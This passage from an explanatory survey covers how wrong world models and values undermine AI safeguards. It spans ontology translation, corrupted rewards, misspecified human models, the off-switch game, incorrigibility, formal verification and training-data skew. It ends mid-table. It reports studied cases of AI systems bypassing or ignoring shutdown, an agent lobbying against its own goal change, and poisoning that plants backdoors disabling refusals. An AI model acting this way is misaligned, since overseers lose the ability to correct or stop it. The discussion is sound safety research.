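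De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best translation found in 10 runs matched the old and new right ends, so the goal stayed the same. The translation also split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. If the goal had been to stand just left of the right end, the same translation would have given the new middle position a utility of about 0.5, although the agent was never meant to stop there.

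An invented example shows a more serious problem. Suppose the maintenance machine's old model has two states for the room, "empty" and "occupied". Working is worth +10 when the room is empty and −1,000 when it is occupied. The improved model distinguishes moving people from still people, whom the motion detector rarely notices. The room's state on each visit doesn't depend on the last visit or on anything the machine did.

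| New state | Chance | Detector fires | Best old match | Inherited utility of working | Intended utility of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 95% | 5% | Empty | +10 | +10 |
| Person moving | 3% | 90% | Occupied | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Person still | 2% | 5% | Empty | +10 | −1,000 |

If the old model put the chances of "empty" and "occupied" at 97% and 3%, with detector rates of 5% and 90%, this translation makes all four terms exactly zero, which is a perfect result by de Blanc's measure. But when the detector is silent, the machine's utility function gives working a value of +6.7, so the machine goes ahead, while the intended utilities give −14.0. The new model correctly puts the chance of a still person at about 2% when the detector is silent, but the utility function treats a room with a still person in it as empty.

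The procedure can't detect the difference because it compares only the models' predictions and, by design, ignores the names of their states. The old model didn't distinguish a still person from an empty room, so the translation can't determine which one the designers cared about unless they specify it.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and hopes it will prompt others to find better ones. The method works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it requires too much computation for large models.

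### When the evidence about value is itself wrong

Designers can let a system learn from feedback which states are valuable, instead of writing a specification. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens if that feedback is false in some states. One of its examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot has to work out the true reward from reports that may be wrong.

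Their first result is that this is impossible without some assumption about the errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every world has a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the errors change so that every reported reward stays the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and if it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start. Everitt and colleagues use the mirror worlds to prove that if every reward function and every pattern of errors is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot that distrusts the shower reward and leaves to bake cakes is no safer, since the cake reward may be the false one.

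Limiting the errors does little to protect the agent. Everitt and colleagues considered worlds where only a few states have false reward reports, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent can still lose almost all the available reward if two reports are wrong, one making a poor state look best and another making an excellent state look worst. With 100 states whose reports might be false, the loss can reach 0.99 per step. This applies even to an agent that treats reports only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward.

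The result changes if the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it can trust those values, because if either were wrong, both states would be giving false reports. An ordinary reward-seeking agent learns about each state only while in it. It would receive a report of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and it couldn't tell whether both reports were true, only the first was false, or only the second was false.

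Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if at most $q$ states give false reports and the agent can observe each reward either from a state known to be reliable or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, most of the reports must be correct. If one state is unreliable, for example, observing each reward from three states is enough.

For agents without such evidence, the paper suggests choosing at random among states with high reported rewards instead of always going to the highest. This limits the damage if good states greatly outnumber falsely reported ones.

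The majority rule suits faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower affects only the reports the robot receives there. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational human behaviour probably needs different assumptions. If a supervisor makes the same mistake everywhere, a majority vote will confirm the mistake.

### Learning the wrong values from accurate observations

A system that infers values from people's behaviour needs a model of how their choices follow from what they want. The usual model is noisy rationality, in which people are more likely to choose better options. If this model is wrong, the system can infer the wrong values even if it has recorded every choice correctly.

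In an invented example, a person repeatedly chooses between a benefit worth 1 now and a benefit worth 3 that arrives four steps later. The person is impatient and multiplies a benefit's value by 0.7 for each step of delay, so the later one feels worth $3\times0.7^4=0.72$. Under noisy rationality, the chance of choosing it is

$$P(\text{later})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-0.72}}\approx 43\%$$

The learner uses the same formula but assumes a discount of 0.95 per step. To explain the 43%, it needs a value $\hat\theta$ with $0.95^4\,\hat\theta=0.72$, which gives $\hat\theta=0.88$. It concludes that the later benefit is worth less than the immediate one, and more observations would make it more certain of this. If it could then provide either benefit immediately, it would choose the one worth 1 over the one worth 3.

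This counts as an error only if the impatience is a mistake and not part of what the person values. The person's choices alone may not show which it is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both a person's values and their way of choosing from one set of data just by looking for the simplest combination. Asking people directly also has problems. In experiments that Hibbard describes in his book, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they preferred it.

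Learners can also be wrong about which options a person had. If someone takes an apple because the pears were out of sight, the choice doesn't show whether they prefer apples to pears. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work showing that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic.

A learner's false assumption about a person may hurt value inference more than the person's irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference far more than the kind of irrationality did when the learner knew which kind it faced. Some kinds even made values easier to infer. But a learner rarely knows the right model, and, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models are known to be wrong in most applications.

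Researchers disagree about how much damage a small error in the human model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both a pessimistic and an optimistic result, measuring the error by KL divergence. The pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel. For any set of observed choices and any assumed model, there is a possible person who matches the model as closely as one likes in every situation, but whose true values are far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred values exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of values.

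To build this person, the proof changes behaviour at exactly the actions that happened to be in the data. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a convenient way. Their optimistic result assumes, roughly, that raising an option's value never makes a person less inclined to choose it. The technical condition is strong log-concavity, with a constant $c>0$ that measures how sharply the choices reveal the values. If $\theta$ is the true value and $\hat\theta$ the inferred one, then

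$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the values.

A proportional limit can still be too loose to help. The impatient person satisfies the condition if the later benefit is worth between 0 and 3. The divergence is about 0.35 with natural logarithms. $c$ is about 0.011 because heavy discounting makes the person's choices respond only weakly to the later benefit. The limit comes to about 62, but the actual squared error is 4.5 and the largest possible on that scale is 9.

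Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, first with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and then with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards their actual behaviour, the error in the inferred goal shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in a policy trained to imitate the same players. A designer who doesn't know in which direction a model is wrong can't improve it this way.

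Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object to how Hong and colleagues measured those errors, because the numerical distance between two reward functions doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. If all the rewards are tiny and one function is the negative of the other, the two are close but rank policies in opposite orders. Two functions can also be far apart and rank policies identically, if one is a large multiple of the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only if both functions rank all policies the same way. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

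For safety, it is better to measure rankings. In the example, the inferred value of 0.88 does harm because it falls below 1. An estimate of 1.5 would also be badly wrong, but would lead to the right choice whenever both benefits were available at once. Still, the two papers address different questions. Skalse and Abate study when a learner is guaranteed to stay close to the truth, whatever the true values are. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that large errors are common, and the experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that they are not for some natural biases.

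### Would a good learner arrive at human concepts anyway?

One reply to these problems is that a capable system will learn roughly the concepts that people have, an idea often called the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, "person" and "injury" refer to real patterns that any good predictor has to represent, so the concepts in a value specification should have counterparts in the system's model and keep them as the model improves. De Blanc relies on a modest version of this hypothesis when he expects two models of the same reality to resemble each other.

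Hibbard's other example is a simple case in its favour. An agent sees two on/off variables that run through a repeating sequence of seven pairs. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to track a seven-step cycle, so the agent has to infer a third variable that it never sees. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 candidate explanations of the shortest kind, and the only set of rules that reproduced the sequence was the one he had used to build the world. However, he had given the agent a language made of on/off variables, so its search was already limited to the right kind of explanation.

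Recent evidence from a trained network is mixed. The Wall model's predictions looked normal in testing even though its rules for distance contradicted each other, so it did not need a sound concept of distance to predict well. The gain from corrected labels suggests that it could learn a better one. Neither case is much evidence about concepts such as health or consent. Hibbard himself expects a future AI with data on billions of people to build a model of society that no human could understand.

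Even if the hypothesis is broadly right, approximate agreement may not be enough. In the room example, the machine's inherited concept of an occupied room agrees with the human one on 98% of visits, but the disagreements in the other 2% lead it to work when it should wait. A planner that searches many options can make such rare disagreements matter more, because an action that harms people the utility function doesn't count as people can score higher than any safe alternative.

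## Which safeguards depend on the system being right about the facts, and which do not?

Designers add safeguards because they expect some of a system's goals, concepts or predictions to be wrong. The maintenance machine might be required to ask a person before starting work whenever it estimates a more than 1% chance that someone is in the room. This rule looks sensible because proceeding stops being worthwhile at just under 1%. But if the machine wrongly believes the chance is 0.1%, the same error leads it to start work when it shouldn't and keeps the rule from making it ask first.

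Some other safeguards would still work, because something other than the machine's estimate triggers them.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Whose information has to be right | Effect of the machine's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person if the chance is above 1% | The machine's estimate | The machine's | It never asks |
| Ask a person before every visit | The start of a visit | The person's | None |
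| A person watches by camera and can stop the machine | What the person sees | The person's | None, if the machine has to obey |
| A lock cuts the power while a badge reader counts someone inside | The badge count | The badge reader's | None |

Each of these safeguards depends on someone or something being right about the room, so each can fail, but the last three don't fail just because the machine is wrong. Suppose the badge reader misses one person in ten, and the machine tries to work on every visit. It then works with a person inside on 0.5% of visits instead of 5%, and the average value of a visit rises from −40.5 to 0.95 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = +4.5. With the 1% rule, the average stays at −40.5.

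*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule for redundant parts. If two parts fail independently, each at most once in $n$ uses, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses. The rule doesn't apply when a safeguard and the planner use the same false estimate, because their failures are not independent.

### The off-switch game

A person with an off switch can supply a fact that the system lacks, but only if the system leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot that wants what is best for a person would do so. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, which the robot is unsure of, and let $\pi(U)$ be the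 probability that the person allows it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to propose and wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

The first term is what the robot expects from letting the person decide, and the second is the better of its other two options. If the person allows every helpful action and stops every harmful one, this becomes

$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

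which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might harm. The person's decision has to carry information for this to work. If the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

The maintenance machine fits this game if the person can see into the room.

| Machine's belief | Proceed at once | Switch off | Propose, person never errs | Propose, person errs 10% of the time |
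|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (true) | −40.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 3.55 |
| 0.1% (false) | 8.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 8.89 |

If the person never errs, even the mistaken machine proposes its action and waits, and the person stops it when the room is occupied. But it calculates an expected gain of only 1 from asking, while a machine with the right estimate calculates 9.5. The game has no penalty for asking. If interrupting the person carried a penalty of 2, the mistaken machine would stop asking and the other would continue.

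An unreliable person makes the difference sharper. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the machine with the true estimate still prefers to ask, while the mistaken one expects slightly more from bypassing the person. It reasons that the person would wrongly stop it far more often than the person would save anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, the noisy rationality described earlier, with a number $\beta$ that sets how error-prone the person is:

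$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=5$, a person would almost never allow work in an occupied room but would refuse it in an empty one about 12% of the time. That error rate is still enough to make the mistaken machine bypass the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch because the car is confident about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of it. They prove that a robot certain of an action's value has a reason to bypass any person who sometimes errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the robot learns about the human's preferences from a signal. If the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.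 According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that always defers is too inefficient to be useful.

The maintenance machine has some uncertainty, but the wrong amount, and it cannot detect this from its own calculations.

### When the system's model of the person is wrong

The off-switch game belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework, in which a person and a system share a reward function that only the person knows. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if designers make a mistake in the system's built-in assumptions.

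In his game, a hidden number $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person knows which it is. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The system has the right formula 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a sign error gives it $2+52\theta$, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. A loss of 50 in 5% of games lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it.

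Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the person can give before the loss occurs. The instruction gives the faulty system information about $\theta$, but no such information can change its choice, because it expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down at either value of $\theta$.

A sign error in the reward is a fault in the goal, but Carey notes that a false prior belief can have the same effect. Suppose the formula is correct but the system gives zero probability to $\theta$ being 1. It is then certain that the risky action is worth 2. When the person tells it to shut down, it can only conclude that the person has made a mistake, even though it believes such mistakes happen less than 1% of the time. Repeating the instruction doesn't help, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

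The earlier guarantees assume that the system draws correct conclusions about the person's values from the evidence, so they don't cover these cases. *Human Control* (2023) states four conditions that are sufficient for a CIRL agent to shut down when it should. Two of them together require the agent to know everything the person has observed. The other two are that the agent can control its own shutdown and that the person never asks for an unnecessary one.

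Carey's main objection is that a shutdown button is meant for occasions when everything else has failed. A button that works only if the whole prior and the whole reward function are right is unlikely to work on those occasions. He prefers a system in which one small, verified module ensures obedience. In his game, a system hard-coded to follow the shutdown instruction gives the person an average of 0.9, even with a 10% chance of the sign error. He also shows that the losses return if a faulty system can foresee the override and steers away from the situations in which it applies.

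*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether such agents' occasional disobedience is desirable or a flaw. The toddler example is a good argument for some discretion, but a system can use discretion well only if it can judge when the person is wrong, and a distorted world model damages that judgement too. Carey's argument is stronger for an emergency stop, because an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than an ignored stop command, although a moving car is an exception.

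Requirements for how an agent should respond to shutdown can also depend on the agent being right about the facts. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to turn them off, don't deceive their programmers, and tend to repair broken safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary with the circumstances. It also allows an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Both changes are reasonable, but if the agent has to judge whether the circumstances hold, a false belief can lead it to conclude that the requirement doesn't apply.

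### Proofs that hold only as far as the world model does

Designers could avoid relying on the system's own judgement by proving in advance that it will behave safely. Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification might rule out sequences useful for making pathogens, and the world model would relate molecular structures to disease.

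The designers provide this world model, and it can be separate from anything the system has learned, so outsiders can inspect it. But it can still be wrong. If the maintenance machine's designers built their model from the same night logs, they could give a valid proof, based on that model, that the machine endangers someone on at most one visit in a thousand, when the true rate is one in twenty.

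Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately. They say first that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The system should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least

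$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This shrinks as plans get longer, like the bound on accumulated prediction errors discussed earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They point out that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

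The last reply is correct and is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't provide a trustworthy $\epsilon$. A team with only night logs would have no reason to pick a large one. The argument from dangerous systems is weaker than it looks because a capable system's accurate predictions might be spread through a network that nobody can interpret, while the proposal needs a model that people can check, preferably before the dangerous system exists.

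Critics think the gap between model and world is too wide for strong guarantees. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs about physical behaviour can at best cover rough approximations over short periods, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He adds that people can't measure starting conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

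A safety proof depends less on accurate predictions of human behavior if it covers everything people might do. The model lists the possible actions instead of predicting which will occur, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. For the maintenance machine, this would mean proving that it never starts with a person inside, however often the room is occupied. The estimate of 0.1% would no longer matter, but the proof would need a sensor with a guaranteed ability to detect people. Some useful systems might fail this test because they are safe only if people behave in the usual way.

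The proposal also includes monitoring after deployment. If observations contradict the world model, a trustworthy backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup is needed because just switching off the controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Designers can also approve a system for a limited time and require a new check before it continues. Monitoring helps if the contradiction appears before the harm, but in the maintenance room the first contradiction might be an injury.

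### Systems that act on an assumption they know to be false

Some designs make a system choose actions using assumptions that differ from its beliefs. The literature review calls one group "ignorance" designs. In these, an agent acts as if some event, such as a shutdown, were certain not to happen, so it has no reason to prevent the event or bring it about.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which he and Xavier O'Rorke describe in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), applies this idea to a system that only answers questions. An ordinary forecaster rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to give answers that come true because people read them. Under the counterfactual design, a random event occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and the system is rewarded for accuracy only then. It therefore gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it, and gains nothing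 by influencing its readers.

The drawback is that people learn only what would happen if nobody saw the answer. If managers ask how many people will be in a building tomorrow, then close the building after reading the forecast, the forecast will be wrong. The design suits questions whose answers don't depend on who reads the forecast. People also have to leave some answers unread, because the system is rewarded only for those. The design removes an incentive to manipulate, but it does not correct a false world model.

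*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) uses a related method, called indifference, to let people change an agent's goal. When they do, the agent receives a reward adjustment equal to the reward it expected under the old goal minus what it expects under the new one, so it gains nothing by delaying the change. Holtman proves that, under his assumptions, the agent always takes the action it would take if its goal were never going to change, even if it can predict the change perfectly.

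He tested this in a simulated car factory where people eventually switch the goal from petrol cars to electric ones. An agent without the payment gave up some production to lobby against the switch, and if its lobbying was effective enough, the switch never happened. An agent with the payment didn't lobby at all. In a more complicated version, where people could also disable equipment if the agent ignored them, the agent with the payment still lobbied at some intermediate levels of influence.

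Holtman calls the resulting behaviour "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, just before the switch, the agent stopped production to build extra petrol-car equipment that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric-car equipment. After the switch, that equipment broke after three steps of use, and the agent was idle from then on. Holtman fixed the second problem by adding a large penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars. This fix requires designers to predict which abilities they may want later.

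The agent's indifference to who controls future goal changes concerns its own calculations, not events in the outside world. Holtman can therefore prove that a learning agent has it as soon as it is switched on, before it has learned anything accurate. A promise never to break a vase can't be guaranteed in the same way, because the agent has to predict what will break the vase. But indifference protects only the process of changing the goal. In Holtman's example, an agent speeds up a factory after wrongly predicting that this is safe, and causes an explosion 20 minutes later.

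### Limits outside the system and an easy way to stop

When other equipment enforces a limit, the system doesn't need to understand why the limit exists. Holtman notes that such limits are often easy to build for narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which can have a physical off switch that none of their own moving parts can damage or block. They are much harder to build for systems that can create or control new equipment without limit, which in his view include any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection. Dalrymple and colleagues list other measures of this kind that might be feasible even if their larger programme isn't, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

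In Holtman's physical design for the factory, the same sensors support both kinds of safeguard. The agent's computer sits in a separate building, and sensors watch a five-metre zone around it. If something enters the zone, they alert people and trigger a penalty in the agent's reward. The alarm works whatever the agent believes, but the penalty deters the agent only if it correctly predicts that its action will trigger the sensors. In Holtman's thought experiment, the agent sends in a robot that looks unlike anything in its records, having wrongly estimated the chance of a penalty at 0.027% per step. The sensors still detect the robot, but the prospect of a penalty did not deter the agent from sending it.

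External limits on a system depend on the people who set them. A list of permitted actions is only as good as what its writers know about each permission's effects, and a network boundary gives no protection if someone has left it open. But people can test a boundary directly, without first working out what the system believes.

Giving a system a penalty-free way to abandon a task helps in a different way. Suppose the maintenance machine loses $c$ points whenever it leaves a job unfinished. It then goes ahead unless it puts the chance of occupancy above

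$$\frac{10+c}{1{,}010}$$

With no penalty for stopping, the machine stops once it puts the chance of hurting someone at just under 1%. A penalty of 20 raises that threshold to almost 3%, so a machine that correctly estimated a 2% chance would proceed in order to avoid the penalty. Without the penalty, the machine would stop on weaker evidence, but its estimate would still have to reach the threshold. A machine that put the chance at 0.1% would proceed in either case.

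In another of Carey's games, a large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing. Setting the reward equal to what the system expected from continuing avoids this, but whether the system still accepts shutdown can then depend on whether avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse or slightly better off.

### An agent that assumes the worst and asks for help

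The rule to ask above 1% failed because it used the machine's single best estimate. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), designed an idealised agent that keeps many world models and judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. To decide which models are plausible, the agent starts with the most probable given its experience and adds the next most probable until their total probability passes a level set by the designers. A higher level admits more models and makes the agent more cautious. At any step, the agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

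Suppose the maintenance machine considers two models. The first, with a probability of 95%, puts occupancy at 0.1% at all hours. The second, with a probability of 5%, puts it at 0.1% at night and 9.9% during the day. Both fit the night logs equally well, so more night logs can't change these probabilities. Before its first daytime visit, a machine that averages the two models gets a daytime occupancy of 0.59%, expects about +4 from working, and starts. If the pessimistic machine has to cover 99% of the probability, it must include both models, and working is worth about −90 under the worse one. It therefore asks the mentor, and can learn from the daytime visits that follow which model is right.

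This improves on the uncertainty penalties discussed earlier, which can vanish when every model learns from the same unrepresentative records. Here, an alternative that the records haven't ruled out keeps its influence. But this protection depends on the level of pessimism. If the machine had to cover only 90% of the probability, it would include only the first model and start work.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any small probability $\delta$ the designers choose, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never cause an unprecedented kind of event. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

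The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions, that one of the agent's models is true and that the set of models is rich enough to include suitably bad possibilities. If the machine has no model in which days differ from nights, for example, its worst case is still 0.1% and it doesn't ask. The calculations are also far beyond any real computer, so a practical version would need approximations that the proofs don't cover. And the guarantee applies only to unprecedented events, so if people have already been hurt in the maintenance room, it doesn't cover another injury there.

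### Separating prediction from action

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose keeping accurate belief and action in different systems. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly. The system has no goals of its own in the world, so it has no incentive to favor beliefs that support a plan or answers that steer people.

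Like Cohen and Hutter's approach, it keeps several theories that fit the data instead of committing to one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bengio's earlier proposal for approximating this, in which a neural network learns to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data. More training should bring the network closer to the correct proportions, so more computation can reduce one source of overconfidence. But it can't add observations that nobody made or theories that the system can't express.

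One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for a separate agent. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that an action proposed by the agent would cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This works like the maintenance machine's 1% rule, except that a different system makes the estimate, which helps if the two systems make different mistakes. But if the guardrail had learned about the building only from the night logs, and considered no theory in which days were different, it would also put the chance of occupancy at 0.1% and let the machine start.

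## Where in a system's surroundings do the distortions come from?

The guardrail and the maintenance machine would make the same mistake because they learned from the same night logs. Language models learn from far more varied material, and much more of it, but what goes into it still depends on accidents and other people's choices. False information can also reach a system through its practice tasks, its sensors or its instructions.

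Evidence that one of these sources distorts a model's output does not by itself show that the system is dangerous. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence, covering a system's predictions, plans, actions and reliability in sustained use. A fault at one level does not necessarily cause a fault at the next.

### What gets written down and collected

Designers want a system to do well in the conditions it will meet, but they can train it only on a sample. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, split the resulting shortfall into three parts. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ in the real world. Let $f^*$ be the best possible model, $f_c$ the best one that the chosen type of network can represent, $f_s$ the one of that type that best fits the sample, and $\hat f$ the one that training actually produces. Then

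$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_s)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{L(f_s)-L(f_c)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{L(f_c)-L(f^*)}_{\text{capacity}}$$

More computing power can reduce the first part, and a larger network can reduce the third. More data will reduce the second only if the data come from the conditions in which the system is used. In one of the paper's examples, a vision model learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them, so it may fail to recognise an insect on another background.

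For a language model, the sample is mostly text from the public web, and its make-up can change even when no one edits the text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection of web text for training language models, for articles from state media. State media here means outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English pages they found, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute an earlier rise, in 2016, to a growing number of controlled pages. They attribute the steep rise after 2024 to many publishers blocking web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. The number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

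This probably has little effect on English text as a whole, because state media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The exact shares depend on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year; under the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Government control affects which subjects and views appear, but it doesn't make an article false.

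Languages with little text online are more exposed to state media. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, and 58.5% of those come from government-controlled outlets, which therefore supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. For Chinese, state media's share is only 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text. The multilingual version also ends in mid-2024, a year before the English one, so a model trained on both would have a year less of news in every language but English. In any language, training data can't cover events after their collection, so a model may mistake a real but recent product or event for an invented one.

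Some of these differences appear in models' answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result the paper describes as correlational. According to Li and colleagues, Waight's team also trained models further on text coordinated by the Chinese state, and the models became more favourable to the Chinese government, which is better evidence of cause.

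*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four regional models adapted from Google's Gemma with prompts about Russian disinformation. The language of the prompt changed all four models' answers, but not always towards the political views associated with each model's main training language.

Skewed sources also matter after training, because many chatbots search for documents and add them to the context before answering. When Li and colleagues supplied models with a country's state-media articles on territorial disputes, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which are aimed at foreign readers. All these studies measured answers, and none gave a model a task in which a slanted belief could cause harm.

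### Text that someone plants

A small number of planted documents can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, even if the training set is huge. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. These results show that percentage can be the wrong measure of how much poisoned text an attack needs. Such attacks once looked impractical because even a small percentage of a huge training set is a great many documents.

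In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This is a failure of a safeguard, not just a false statement, but it happened in a laboratory, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted early survive realistic safety training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor.

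These experiments also planted a triggered behaviour, not a false belief. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so little in the clean data contradicts the planted response. Planting a false claim about a famous event might take many more documents, because the data also contains thousands of accurate accounts, whereas for an obscure subject it might contain none.

That possibility is central to a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training an open language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than attract human readers. Researchers who call this tactic "LLM grooming" write more cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*,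 published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Their test covered 15 false stories, according to the news site The Decoder.

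Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times in each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. They also measured how often the answers cited a Pravda site, which varied greatly with the type of question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
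|---|---|---|
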